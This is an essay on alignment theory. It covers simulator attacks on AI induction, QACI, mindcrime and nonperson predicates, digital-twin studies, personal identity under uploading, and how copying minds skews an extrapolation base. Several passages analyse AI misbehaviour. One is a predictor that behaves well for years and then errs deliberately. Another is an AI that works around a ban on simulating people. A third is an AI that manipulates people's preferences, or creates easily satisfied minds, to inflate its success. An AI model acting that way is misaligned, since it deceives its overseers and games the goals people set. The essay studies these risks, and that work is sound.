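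Doubts about universal induction therefore mainly weaken the case that formulas like Christiano's are in danger. They are less reassuring about an AI that comes to believe it is simulated, because it could reach that conclusion by ordinary argument, as some people do. According to one of the Arbital replies, existing techniques probably wouldn't lead to extreme confidence in that conclusion.

### Finding a file instead of a mind

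Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, has proposed a different way to define what someone would decide, called question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). It was partly inspired by Kosoy's PreDCA, but it looks for a file instead of a program that resembles an agent. Suppose the smoker receives a computer file filled with random data, spends a day with it, and saves a second file as her answer. The AI's goal refers to what she would have saved if the first file had contained something else, such as a question about how the AI should treat people who smoke. Her answer might include a further question for another imagined day, so a chain of days could replace a long reflection.

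The file works as an address. If it contains a megabyte of random data, the chance that another given megabyte matches it by accident is 1 in 2^8,000,000. But the AI still has to find the file in a world model that doesn't label it, which *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists as the "blob location problem".

*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a mathematical function that cuts a world into the file and everything else. A second function puts a different file into the gap. Applying the same cut to other possible worlds will nearly always produce garbage. The hope is that enough cuts will work for both the question and the answer to outweigh the rest. Leake explains the reasoning through a conversation in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson give a version of the mathematics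 that they believe fills in most of the critical details.

QACI has an advantage over Christiano's formula because the AI never needs a self-contained program that simulates a person. It only has to predict how a real person would react to a slightly different day. The Alignment Research Center's later report on eliciting latent knowledge moved in a similar direction, basing its definition on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection. Christiano explained that imaginary people in very unfamiliar surroundings might reach bad conclusions.

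A random file rules out accidental matches but not deliberate copies. Simulators who reproduce the smoker's day will reproduce her file, and the cut will work as well in their world as in ours. Garbage may average out across many worlds, but the simulators would bias all their answers in the direction they chose. QACI doesn't require the AI to give up any true belief, and if the woman and the AI were in a simulation, QACI could still find her file there. For the same reason, it doesn't reduce the weight the prior gives the simulators.

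### Charging for computing time

A prior could also penalize slow programs. In one version, each doubling of a program's running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length, so the penalty for a program that takes 10^30 steps is about 100 bits. A stricter version excludes every program whose running time exceeds a fixed limit. Simulating the smoker's room takes far less time than simulating another civilization that simulates the room, so either version seems to favour the real woman.

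*Some problems with making induction benign* doubts that this would be enough, because a program could reason briefly about the chance that Earth is under alien control and what the aliens would want to say, without simulating them. A commenter wondered how the program could know what the aliens had chosen without a simulation. If the only quick method is a rough guess, the program may predict the smoker less accurately than a plain model of her does. This repair therefore depends mainly on whether short reasoning can replace a long simulation.

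Limits on computation time also exclude true explanations. A commenter on the former sceptic's post points out that our universe is extremely inefficient to compute, so a strict limit would usually rule out the real laws of physics as a complete explanation. A defender of such limits replied that scientists use fast approximations anyway, which can give very good predictions.

That is a reasonable defence for a predictor, but it is weaker when the AI needs the explanation to contain someone it can point to. The fastest accurate program for predicting the smoker's messages might be a set of shortcuts about typing habits and clinic conversations, with no part that corresponds to her. The limit would then exclude the simulators, but it would also leave the AI without a representation of the woman to point to.

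The defender also noted that a predictor of this kind can make only a limited number of errors, roughly equal to the length of the best program that runs within the time allowed. A critic answered that a program with aims of its own could predict perfectly for years and then deliberately err when it mattered, so the limit doesn't restrict how much damage a single error does.

### Telling the AI to ignore simulators

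The most direct fix is to have the AI assume that it isn't simulated. If it is simulated, the assumption is false but perhaps harmless, because an AI that serves the simulated smoker is doing what its designers would want.

The assumption is hard to write down. The aliens in *Some problems with making induction benign* could use some of their spare planets as "zoos", physical copies of Earth where tiny machines influence what the person in the sealed room writes. A rule against simulations wouldn't exclude zoos, because they aren't simulated. A broader rule against hidden interference might also exclude true and useful beliefs, such as the belief that a tobacco company is editing the smoker's messages.

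Yudkowsky would prefer that an AI not think about distant superintelligences at all unless it is designed to act fully independently. One person replied that it is futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that people can imagine. Yudkowsky also suggests that the AI's beliefs about its surroundings should never be enough on their own to cause a catastrophe, and that some checks should use a signal that the programmers control directly. The programmers can decide whether that signal arrives, even if a distant superintelligence can affect what the AI thinks caused it.

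Another approach leaves the AI's beliefs unchanged but weights each possibility by how much the AI's choice would matter if it were true. Suppose the AI considers a simulation a million times likelier than the ordinary world, but its choice would have a billion times as much effect in the ordinary world. The ordinary world should then count a thousand times more in its decision. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* notes that an AI with the correct goal would do this without any special rule.

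According to the post, a rule written by hand would probably fail because designers would have to say in advance which parts of the universe are important. If they were wrong, the aliens could give their zoos access to a region that the rule overvalued.

The AI also can't rely on already having the correct goal if it is still learning that goal by watching the smoker, because anyone who controls its predictions about her also controls the goal it learns. The same commenter suggests two defences. The AI could treat its own program code as needing almost no description, so that "the world in which this code is running" becomes a short way to specify its location. It could also learn the smoker's aims mainly from the times when its hypotheses agree about what she will do. Simulators who want to avoid detection would make their version of her differ only late, so her near future would be fairly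 safe to learn from.

In this way the AI might learn that she wants to get through next week without a cigarette. It would have to give little weight to what she would conclude after years of reflection, because the real and the simulated woman are most likely to differ in those conclusions.

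## Creating persons while trying to model them

To predict what the smoker would conclude after years of reflection, an AI needs a model of her that can reflect. A rough model might predict whether she will smoke tomorrow, but what she would think after reading a hundred books depends on her memories, her habits of reasoning and how these change one another. The best predictor may be a simulation so detailed that it is a person. That person could be frightened or in pain, and would stop existing once the AI had its answer and deleted the simulation.

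In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compares this problem to the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles, but later ones predicted them far better by simulating a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment. An AI that kept improving its models of people might also end up simulating them. A good enough model of Yudkowsky, asked who it was, would give his name and claim to have experiences, for much the same reasons that he does. That model could be a person, though perhaps not Yudkowsky himself.

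An AI could create an enormous number of such people, because it may try out trillions of hypotheses about someone and discard nearly all of them. Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for harm to beings inside a computation. Yudkowsky's article *Mindcrime* adds that an AI could create persons without modelling anyone, for example if its most efficient program for allocating memory happened to be conscious. Nobody would notice either kind of harm by watching what the AI did in the world.

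### A test that may err in one direction

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI applies to a computation before running it. The test returns 1 for every person, and either 0 or 1 for everything else. A 0 means the computation is certainly not a person, so it is safe to run in that respect. A 1 means it may or may not be a person. *Mindcrime* labels the two answers "Not a person" and "Don't know".

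A nonperson predicate is easier to write than a definition of personhood because the designer can leave the difficult cases unsettled. The designer only needs to find something that every person must have and show that a program lacks it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, proposes three such requirements: agency, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, and self-awareness. Ward doubts that they are sufficient for personhood, but a nonperson predicate needs only necessary conditions. If Ward is right, a program that certainly lacks any of the three is not a person. It might still be able to suffer, as an animal without self-awareness presumably can, so a designer who wants to prevent suffering needs a stricter test.

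A test that always returned 1 would never wrongly clear a person, but it would also never let the AI run anything. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't have a much better test. The test may wrongly flag a model that isn't a person, but it must never clear one that is. If an AI considered a trillion models that were people, and the test wrongly cleared one in a million, the AI would create a million people.

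### Four models and three theories of consciousness

The correct result of a test for consciousness depends on what makes something conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on the processes a system carries out, whatever the system is made of. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Defenders of the biological view, following the philosopher John Searle, hold that it depends on properties of living tissue.

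The table applies these views to four ways of predicting people. Individual theorists might dissent from some entries.

| Model | Functionalist | Integrated-information theorist | Defender of biological consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of a person's replies | 0 for reading it, perhaps 1 for making it | 0 on an ordinary computer | 0 |
| Statistical model of voters | 0 | 0 on an ordinary computer | 0 |
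| Language model playing a named person | 1 | 0 on an ordinary computer | 0 |
| Whole-brain emulation | 1 | 0 on an ordinary computer, 1 on hardware connected like a brain | 0 |

A lookup table stores a reply to every possible message. For messages of just 1,000 bits it would need 2^1000 entries, or about 10^301, so nobody could build it. Most functionalists would say the table is not a person, because finding an entry involves none of the processes that go on in someone who is thinking. But if the AI filled in the entries by simulating the smoker's response to each message, it might create a person for every entry, and the finished table would contain no sign of them. The test therefore has to cover how the AI builds a model as well as how it runs one.

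The statistical model might consist of a few dozen numbers that relate age, income and past votes to opinions. Everyone would agree that it isn't a person. It could estimate how many women her age want to stop smoking, but not what she herself would conclude after years of thought.

When a language model plays the smoker, it isn't obvious whether to test the whole network, which can play thousands of people, or the character it is playing at the moment. Ward finds the evidence about current language models inconclusive on the three requirements, so a functionalist has a reason to return 1.

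A whole-brain emulation copies a brain's neurons and connections in software. For a functionalist, this is the clearest case of a program that could be a person. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of the physical machine affect one another, not on the program it runs. These interactions are much less integrated in an ordinary computer than in a brain, so the same emulation could be unconscious on an ordinary computer and conscious on a machine with a different physical design. A test that examined only the program couldn't distinguish the two cases.

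Yudkowsky says that a designer with several nonperson predicates can run anything for which at least one of them returns 0. That holds only if each predicate is known never to return 0 for a person. The three columns in the table are disputed theories, and the third has a 0 for everything, so the same rule would let the designer run anything. A designer who thought functionalism had an even chance of being true would then run an emulation with roughly an even chance of creating a person. A safer rule requires a 0 from every theory the designer takes seriously. Under that rule the voter model passes, a lookup table passes if the AI made it harmlessly, and the other two don't pass.

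### Signs of consciousness in AI systems

Researchers have tried to make the functionalist column less dependent on intuition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts how, in 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators from five scientific theories of consciousness. The indicators are properties that an inspector could look for in an AI system. According to global workspace theory, one of the five, information becomes conscious, roughly speaking, when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once, so an inspector would check whether an AI has a similar arrangement. The group concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties.

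*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Butlin and colleagues adopted functionalism as a working hypothesis because it makes the question testable, without claiming to have established it. In 2025 they argued that the method could accommodate other theories. Campero's 2024 list of indicators is closer to the worry about mindcrime because it concerns conscious states that feel good or bad.

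The indicators would make a poor nonperson predicate, which they were not designed to be. A system with few of them is less likely to be conscious if the theories are right, but that isn't enough for the predicate to return 0. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) reports Koch's objection that an indicator's weight as evidence comes from biological cases, and that nobody has independent grounds to assume it carries over to machines. The audit also illustrates how a transferred test can fail. A test developed on humans looks for two separate states in a system's responses. On simulated data that varied smoothly, with no such division, the unmodified test reported two states in 651 of 1,000 runs at its worst setting.

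### Why a useful test is hard to build

Some classes of program can compute anything a computer can, so no test can safely declare every program in such a class free of persons. *Mindcrime* gives the example of gravitational models, where an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer and run a person, even though a model of the solar system looks harmless. A designer could instead clear small programs one at a time. A model of the Sun and eight planets, with six 64-bit numbers for each body, takes up 9 × 6 × 64 = 3,456 bits, which is surely too little to hold a mind. A size limit like this would clear many scientific models, but no large language model.

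An AI trying hard to predict people will also look for ways around a prohibition. If its designers forbid it from simulating neurons, the next best method might be to simulate small clusters of neurons, or to write out the smoker's inner monologue sentence by sentence. Yudkowsky expects the best remaining method to be unusually likely to contain a person in a form the designers hadn't imagined. But a stricter test of which models are allowed might reject every useful one, and the AI needs some model of the smoker to help her.

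The economist Robin Hanson asked why designers have to solve this before building the AI, when a capable AI could work out the answer. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. Commenters suggested that the AI could reason about a forbidden model without running it, but one of them pointed out that this reasoning is also a computation and would have to pass the test. A careful derivation of what the smoker would say next might go through much the same steps as a simulation of her.

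The same problem arises when an AI has to check that a brain emulation is accurate. It might run millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, and every million runs would create a million short-lived people with about 116 days of experience between them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, would rather have the AI verify individual neurons and connections, up to perhaps two interacting columns of the cortex, and infer that the whole brain will work. But small errors might all go in the same direction and add up. If every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, each could pass inspection while the person became psychotic. Christiano suggested judging a model by whether a capable examiner could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. That test would probably catch the serotonin error, but it requires running the model so that the examiner can observe its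 behaviour.

### Avoiding models of humans

Given these difficulties, designers could try to build systems that don't model people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) recommend more research on this. Mindcrime is one of their reasons, and another is that people can more reliably judge the output of an AI that doesn't model them. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and people find the plan convincing. If the AI knows a lot about trains and nothing about people, the plan's appeal is good evidence that it would work. If the AI also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a bad plan that looks good.

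It is hard to keep an AI from modelling humans. An AI designing a transit system has to consider what suits the passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. It is also unclear how people would use a machine that only proves theorems to make the future better.

For extrapolated volition, avoiding detailed models of people could only be a temporary measure, because the proposal consists of modelling what people would want. *Mindcrime* suggests that an AI might accomplish something important without modelling minds in detail, and people could then study consciousness before asking any machine to extrapolate what they would want. This seems the most cautious option, provided that such an AI is useful enough for its builders to be willing to wait.

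### How far coarse models get

Another way to avoid creating a person is to keep the models of people coarse. Yudkowsky doubts that this is safe in general, because the parts of a model that its designer calls "abstract" still take part in the computation, and the whole might be conscious. This objection is weak for a model with a few dozen numbers, but much more important if useful predictions require a larger model. There is now evidence on how much existing methods can predict about individuals.

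Researchers make "digital twins" by giving a language model information about a real person and asking it to answer as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The resulting agents gave the same answers as their originals to 69% of questions from a large social survey. The participants repeated 81% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later, so the agents were about 85% as accurate as the people they modeled. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) cite revised figures from the same project: 83% with interviews alone and 86% with survey answers added. Agents that knew only demographic facts scored 74%, so most of the score didn't depend on the interview.

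*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies comparing people who had already answered more than 500 questions with their digital twins. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, twins given all of those earlier answers scored 0.748, twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins with the full set of answers were somewhat better at predicting which people would answer higher than others, with an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins.

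Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a twin can score well while containing little information about the person it models. Suppose people on average rate a policy at 60 out of 100 and the smoker rates it at 80. A twin that predicts 60 is only 20 points off, but it has predicted the average person's rating. In all four datasets Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the twins, by 1 to 3 points out of 100.

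In a dataset where the same people answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation in how they departed from the average was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz and disliking cilantro. The language model recovered about a tenth of it, while the person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Training the model further on human answers made it worse at recovering this variation.

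Other recent results vary with the task:

- Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found a median correlation of 0.028 between twins and their originals across 12 behavioural experiments, even where the twins reproduced the average effect. In a political study chosen to favour the twins, the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 0.222.
- Kinzinger and Hartmann used answers from a long-running German household survey and reached a correlation of 0.59 on questions they had held back. These came from the same survey as the background answers, which may have made them easier to predict.
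- Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Having the posts didn't consistently improve the answers.

These twins are far from emulations, and their errors suggest that today's methods don't reconstruct individual minds in any detail. That is weak evidence that these methods don't create copies of the people they imitate. It is even weaker evidence against a language model being conscious in some other way, since a bad imitation of the smoker could still be a conscious being.

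Better prediction doesn't always require a more lifelike model, either. Ahn and colleagues also fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical formula, to the same background records. It explained 15% of the variation in people's departures from the average in one dataset and 9% in another. The language model explained 5% and 4%. None of the three theorists would count the formula as a person. But the formula had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to each question, which the language model did not. No such answers exist for what people would conclude after long reflection. Coarse models may therefore be good enough to help her this week but fail at extrapolation, where detailed simulation is most tempting.

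### Asking the people modelled

An AI that needs detailed models of people could at least ask them first. Park and colleagues worked with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months on consent. They told participants that the agents would simulate their possible behaviour, that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more about them. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will honour requests to remove data. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Park thinks an agent should belong to the person it portrays, as genetic data should. The team keeps a log so that people can see what their agents do.

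These rules are sensible if the model is only a portrait of someone. If it were a person, they would give one person ownership of another, and a request to withdraw could be a request to destroy somebody. The smoker can agree to the use of her data, but she can't consent on someone else's behalf to being created, questioned and deleted. A detailed model might remember having agreed, since it would start with her memories. That is better than no consent, but the model might change its mind on discovering what it is. The remembered agreement would mean more if the AI regularly asked the model whether to continue and followed its answer, but few designers of a prediction method would think to include this step.

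### Whether the model's own wishes would count

The extrapolation base in Yudkowsky's plan is the humans now alive, so it would not initially include a person who exists only inside an AI's calculation. A reply under *Nonperson Predicates* says that "sentient being" and "the class I am to extrapolate" can have different definitions. Designers could specify the second class by pointing to existing people and let the AI work out the first, if they were sure it would not create anyone while doing so. The same reply notes that pointing works fairly well today because few things fall between people and everything else. An AI that builds models at every level of detail would create many things in between.

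There are good reasons to exclude such persons at first from the base, the group whose wishes the extrapolation starts from. The AI decides how many models to run, so if every person it created this way joined the base, its choice of hypotheses would change whose wishes it served, much as people could gain votes by copying themselves. But infants and chimpanzees deserve protection from cruelty whether or not they are in the base, and so would a person made of software.

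Extrapolated humanity could decide later whether to admit these persons, as with chimpanzees, but by then the AI may have deleted them. Saving each model's state instead of erasing it would keep the decision open, though trillions of hypotheses might require too much storage. It also would not undo suffering that had already happened.

The hardest case is a model that completes the reflection. The modelled woman has read the books, changed her mind about smoking and about her sister, and reached the conclusions that the AI attributes to the woman in the flat. If she is a person, the AI is treating her considered judgement as somebody else's volition. Her own wishes, which might include going on living after she has answered, would have no influence unless the designers had provided for them.

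## Who counts once people are copied, enhanced or merged with machines

Suppose an AI has correctly identified the smoker, her mind and her wish to quit. Twenty years later she has a daughter, an implant that improves her memory, and a software copy of herself that works night shifts at the clinic. The AI needs a rule for who belongs in the extrapolation base.

A fixed rule covers the people alive on a certain date, with their minds as they were then. A tracking rule covers those people as they change and also includes their successors, such as children and copies. Under a fixed rule dated today, the AI would extrapolate the smoker as she is now and leave out the daughter and the copy. Under a tracking rule, it would extrapolate the smoker with her implant, and perhaps the other two as well.

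### What each rule gets wrong

An AI with a fixed list of people to serve would go on serving that list after everyone on it had died. Unless medicine greatly extends lives, nobody on a list made today will be alive in 130 years. One commenter on Arbital's page imagines a mother of many children who wants to give weight to future generations. A fixed list would give them weight only if the people on it care about their descendants.

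A fixed rule also leaves out whatever people learn after the date. Extrapolation partly makes up for this, because the AI is supposed to predict how people would think after growing up further together. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that some of our future wishes depend on decisions that nobody has made or can predict. He wants the AI to leave those options open until people decide, and it would have to consult people as they are by then to learn their decision. He also compares America in 1800 with America in 2000, and supposes that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI with a list fixed in 1800 would have suited the Americans of 2000 only if it had predicted two centuries of moral change.

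A tracking rule accounts for such changes as they happen, but the AI helps to cause them. Yudkowsky notes that his procedure's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future it examines. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of evaluation that would avoid an infinite loop. Predicting a future without the AI isn't a safe substitute because, according to Arbital, people left to themselves for a thousand years might accidentally turn themselves into blissful idlers while trying to modify their own brains.

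Yudkowsky's plan combines the two rules by starting with a fixed list of members that later rounds could expand or shrink. He says that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility but wouldn't build in a safeguard, because the designers would then be deciding for humanity.

A tracking rule also needs a definition of "successor". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, describes a similar difficulty: people who worry about humanity's survival need a sense of "us" broad enough to include our distant descendants, even if they belong to a new species, but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. Sauchelli suggests that a new species might continue us if it descended from us in the biological sense and kept most of the traits that matter to our identity.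 Both conditions seem necessary for an extrapolation base. With only the second, an AI that imitated the smoker well enough could count as her successor.

### Whether an upload would be her

Suppose a machine scans the smoker's brain and produces an emulation that remembers her life and wants to quit smoking. If we assume the emulation is a person, we still have to ask whether it is the same person as the smoker.

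Sauchelli describes two main approaches. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, which persists as long as its internal organisation continues. Defenders of the psychological approach hold that each of us is a mind or self, which persists as long as enough of its mental states are connected in the right way. They disagree about which states matter, how many connections are enough, and whether the connections have to run through the same brain. The psychological approach is supported by the fact that many people think the smoker would wake up in a new body if surgeons moved her brain into it and her memories went with it.

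In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into a different body, and that both resulting people remember his life and have his character. If only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, so it would be odd to count two successful transplants as a failure. But one man can't be identical to two men. Parfit concluded that neither is him, but that division is about as good as ordinary survival, because each has the psychological connections to him that we care about.

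In 2010, David Chalmers examined whether a person survives being uploaded and found arguments on both sides. If a brain scan leaves the original person unharmed, she is plainly still herself and the emulation is someone else. Destroying her at the same moment wouldn't seem to change who the emulation is. But surgeons could instead replace 1% of her brain each month with circuits that work the same way. After 100 months her whole brain would be artificial, yet she wouldn't seem to have ceased to exist in any one month. Chalmers wrote that he would be happy to upload himself gradually.

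The table assumes a version of the psychological account that doesn't require the original brain.

| Case | Biological account | Psychological account | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scan destroys her brain, and one emulation runs | She is dead | She survives as the emulation | What matters survives |
| The scan leaves her unharmed, and one emulation runs | She is the woman in the flat | Both continue her mind, so the account needs a tie-breaker | Both have what matters |
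| The scan destroys her brain, and two emulations run | She is dead | They can't both be her | Both have what matters |
| Her body lives on without memory or experience | She survives | She no longer exists | What matters is gone |

Yudkowsky's base leaves out the dead, so an AI that followed the biological account would count the smoker as dead once she uploaded and drop her from the base, even if her emulation had exactly the same wishes. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively takes the opposite view, that uploading can count as survival, and compares it to waking from a coma.

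Parfit's view seems the most useful for extrapolating what someone wants. The AI starts from that person's wants, so the continuity of those wants matters more than whether a later person counts as the same person. But psychological continuity comes in degrees and can connect one person to any number of successors, so an AI that tracked it would still need to decide how much weight to give each successor.

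### What scientists can emulate

Nobody is close to uploading a human being. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on this wiring correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and extends its mouthparts to feed.

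In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. That year, researchers also used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons. They built it from general data about mouse brains, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse and wouldn't count as any mouse's successor.

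As of 2026, nobody has demonstrated an emulation of an individual mammal's brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how strongly neurons affect one another and how those effects change with learning. Without that information, an emulation of the smoker might have the layout of her brain but not her memories or her wish to quit.

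If the extrapolation base includes AI systems, copying could become a problem much sooner, because anyone with enough hardware can already run thousands of copies of a trained model.

### A majority made of one woman

Suppose the base contains 1,000 people with equal weight, so each has 0.1% of the total. One of them, now an emulation, makes 1,000 copies of herself. The base now has 2,000 people, and she and her copies together hold 1,001/2,000 of the weight, or 50.05%. Each other person's share has fallen to 0.05%.

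Someone might have an innocent reason to copy herself. In *New in Draft*, Eric Schwitzgebel mentions Robin Hanson's idea that people might do so to make a decision. A woman who can't decide whether to marry could create a thousand duplicates, give them plenty of time to think, and follow their advice if 900 of them agree. The duplicates would then cease to exist. But if an AI consulted the base while they still existed, it would count this one woman as half of humanity.

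Under Yudkowsky's plan, a determined 10% could cancel the weak preference of a much larger group, so a group can have influence without being a majority. The woman needs only 110 copies to reach 10% (111 of 1,110), and her copies will all share whatever settled preferences she has.

Even fewer copies could do great damage under one method of combining wishes, in which people bargain over what the AI should do and a random person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to create a hell for everybody else. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and such a hell is worth −100. With one such person among 1,000, the expected loss from the random draw is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. If he makes ten copies of himself, the chance of drawing him or a copy is 11/1,010, or about 1.09%, and the expected loss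 rises to 1.09. The others would then give up almost anything to avoid the draw. Arbital's page accepts the objection and rejects this method.

### Splitting a vote, weighting copies or freezing the list

The principle of one person, one vote assumes that people are hard to produce. *Ideas wanted*, an appeal for suggestions on behalf of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what would happen to democracy if one person could be copied repeatedly. Bostrom and Shulman answer that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society has to change the voting rule or regulate the production of minds.

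Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that a person who copies herself might have to share her voting power with the copies. They support this by predicting that if humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones. Under this rule, the 1,001 women would still have 0.1% between them, so copying would gain them nothing. A similar rule could let a mind formed by merging two people keep both votes, so nobody would lose influence by merging.

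Splitting one vote among copies works well on the first day but becomes unfair later. In Schwitzgebel's example, an AI person named Shriya duplicates herself. One Shriya works long hours in a laboratory while the other stays at home with a newborn, and they develop different memories, values and habits. After thirty years they may have little more in common than sisters. Under a permanent split, each would still have half a vote, and each of the 1,001 women would have about a thousandth of one.

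Such a rule also seems to conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. They answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. For example, a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. An AI could likewise protect every copy from cruelty without giving each one a full share in the extrapolation.

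Another approach gives copies more weight as they become different people. Schwitzgebel suggests something similar for death, that erasing a duplicate made yesterday seems less tragic than erasing one who has lived her own life for years. For voting, each copy could get *d* votes, where *d* is how far she has diverged, from 0 for an exact copy to 1 for a separate person. The woman and her copies would then hold (1 + 1,000*d*)/(1,000 + 1,000*d*) of the votes.

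| Rule | Exact copies | Copies with *d* = 0.1 | Separate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full vote each | 50.05% | 50.05% | 50.05% |
| One vote split among them | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weight by divergence | 0.1% | 9.2% | 50.05% |
| List frozen before the copying | 0.1%, all hers | 0.1%, all hers | 0.1%, all hers |

Weighting by divergence seems fairer to the two Shriyas, but the woman can exploit it by waiting for her copies to diverge, or by adding random changes to each copy when she makes it. The AI could count only differences in what the copies want, so that 1,001 women who still agreed would share one vote. But by the same reasoning, two strangers who happened to want the same things should also share one vote.

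Limits on timing don't solve the problem either. Schwitzgebel considers making copies wait seven years before they can vote, but this would only delay the woman's majority. He also considers letting each person duplicate once a year. If she and all her copies did so, there would be 1,024 of them after ten years, enough to outnumber the other 999 people. He suggests that AI persons might instead have to reproduce with costs and delays like those of humans, though they could find this needlessly restrictive.

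Even the number of minds can be a poor guide to how much thinking or feeling goes on. If someone saved money by running her copies at a hundredth of normal speed, 1,000 of them would need roughly as much processing as ten at full speed. Schwitzgebel asks whether a slow mind should have a correspondingly small vote. If so, a fast mind would presumably get a large one, and rich people could gain influence by paying to run faster.

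Freezing the list avoids most of these problems if the cutoff date has passed before anyone hears about it. If designers announced a future date, people would have a reason to make copies before it, like the billionaire in Schwitzgebel's example who creates a million duplicates just before an election. Freezing seems the best rule for an AI that extrapolates humanity's wishes once. An institution that consults people repeatedly might do better to split a person's vote when that person is copied, then let the copies earn full votes no faster than human children grow up.

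### Making people easier to satisfy

Like people, an AI could manipulate the base. Suppose it considers the smoker equally likely to want to quit or to be content to keep smoking. If she is content, it can satisfy 90% of what she wants by ordering cigarettes. If she wants to quit, it can satisfy only 40%, because quitting is hard. If it finds out which is true and then helps her, it can expect to satisfy 65% on average. If it first persuades her to be content, it can expect to satisfy 90%.

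Enhancement gives an AI another way to change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. A person might want an implant that strengthens her self-control, which would bring her closer to the person she wishes to be, the same person that extrapolation is meant to describe. But if the AI designs the implant, the AI could also make her slightly less ambitious or slightly fonder of whatever it can easily provide. She might sincerely approve of the result afterwards, since the implant would have changed the standards by which she judges it.

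The AI could also add new members to the group instead of changing the old ones. Shulman and Bostrom point out that designers could give a digital mind preferences that are trivial to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist or that somebody presses a red button once. Suppose the AI satisfies 60% of the wants of 1,000 people. If it creates 9,000 minds that want only the button pressed, and presses it, average satisfaction rises to (1,000 × 0.6 + 9,000 × 1)/10,000, or 96%, although nobody in the original group is better off.

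Forbidding all such engineering as an attack on the base would be too simple. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of contented digital minds who support lasting protections for humans, because humans might otherwise be outnumbered and lose those protections. They are uneasy about designing people to consent, and compare it to choosing a child's opinions by genetic engineering. If the tracking rule counts these protective minds, it seems it must also count the ones who want a button pressed.

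One proposed remedy is to point the AI at a historical fact that it can't influence. Its goal might refer to what the smoker wanted on 1 January, before the AI had spoken to her. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong and colleagues gave a mathematical version of this idea in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it works by discovering facts about the environment that don't depend on the agent's actions. They proved that an agent with such a process can't gain by steering what it learns towards an easier goal. Persuading the smoker in February doesn't change what she wanted in January, so the AI can do no better than the honest 65%.

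The remedy has the same drawback as a fixed list. Suppose that in January the smoker wants nothing to do with her sister, and in June they make peace without any help from the AI. An AI that serves her January wishes would keep the sisters apart unless its extrapolation had included the reconciliation. If she protested, the AI would treat that only as evidence about who she was in January, so she could no longer correct it by telling it what she wants now.

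It is also hard to choose a date before AI had any influence. By 2026, chatbots and recommendation systems were already affecting what people wanted. An earlier date would reduce this influence, but it would exclude more people and leave the AI with less evidence about the minds it is supposed to extrapolate.

Yudkowsky would require much more agreement before an AI actively steers people into a particular future than before it prevents something they would regret. This distinction between commands and vetoes suggests a compromise in which an AI takes its aims from people as they were on a past date and lets people living later veto its actions. The AI would then gain nothing by giving those later people wants that are easier to satisfy. It might still gain by making them too complacent to object, but this danger is narrower, and designers could watch for it.

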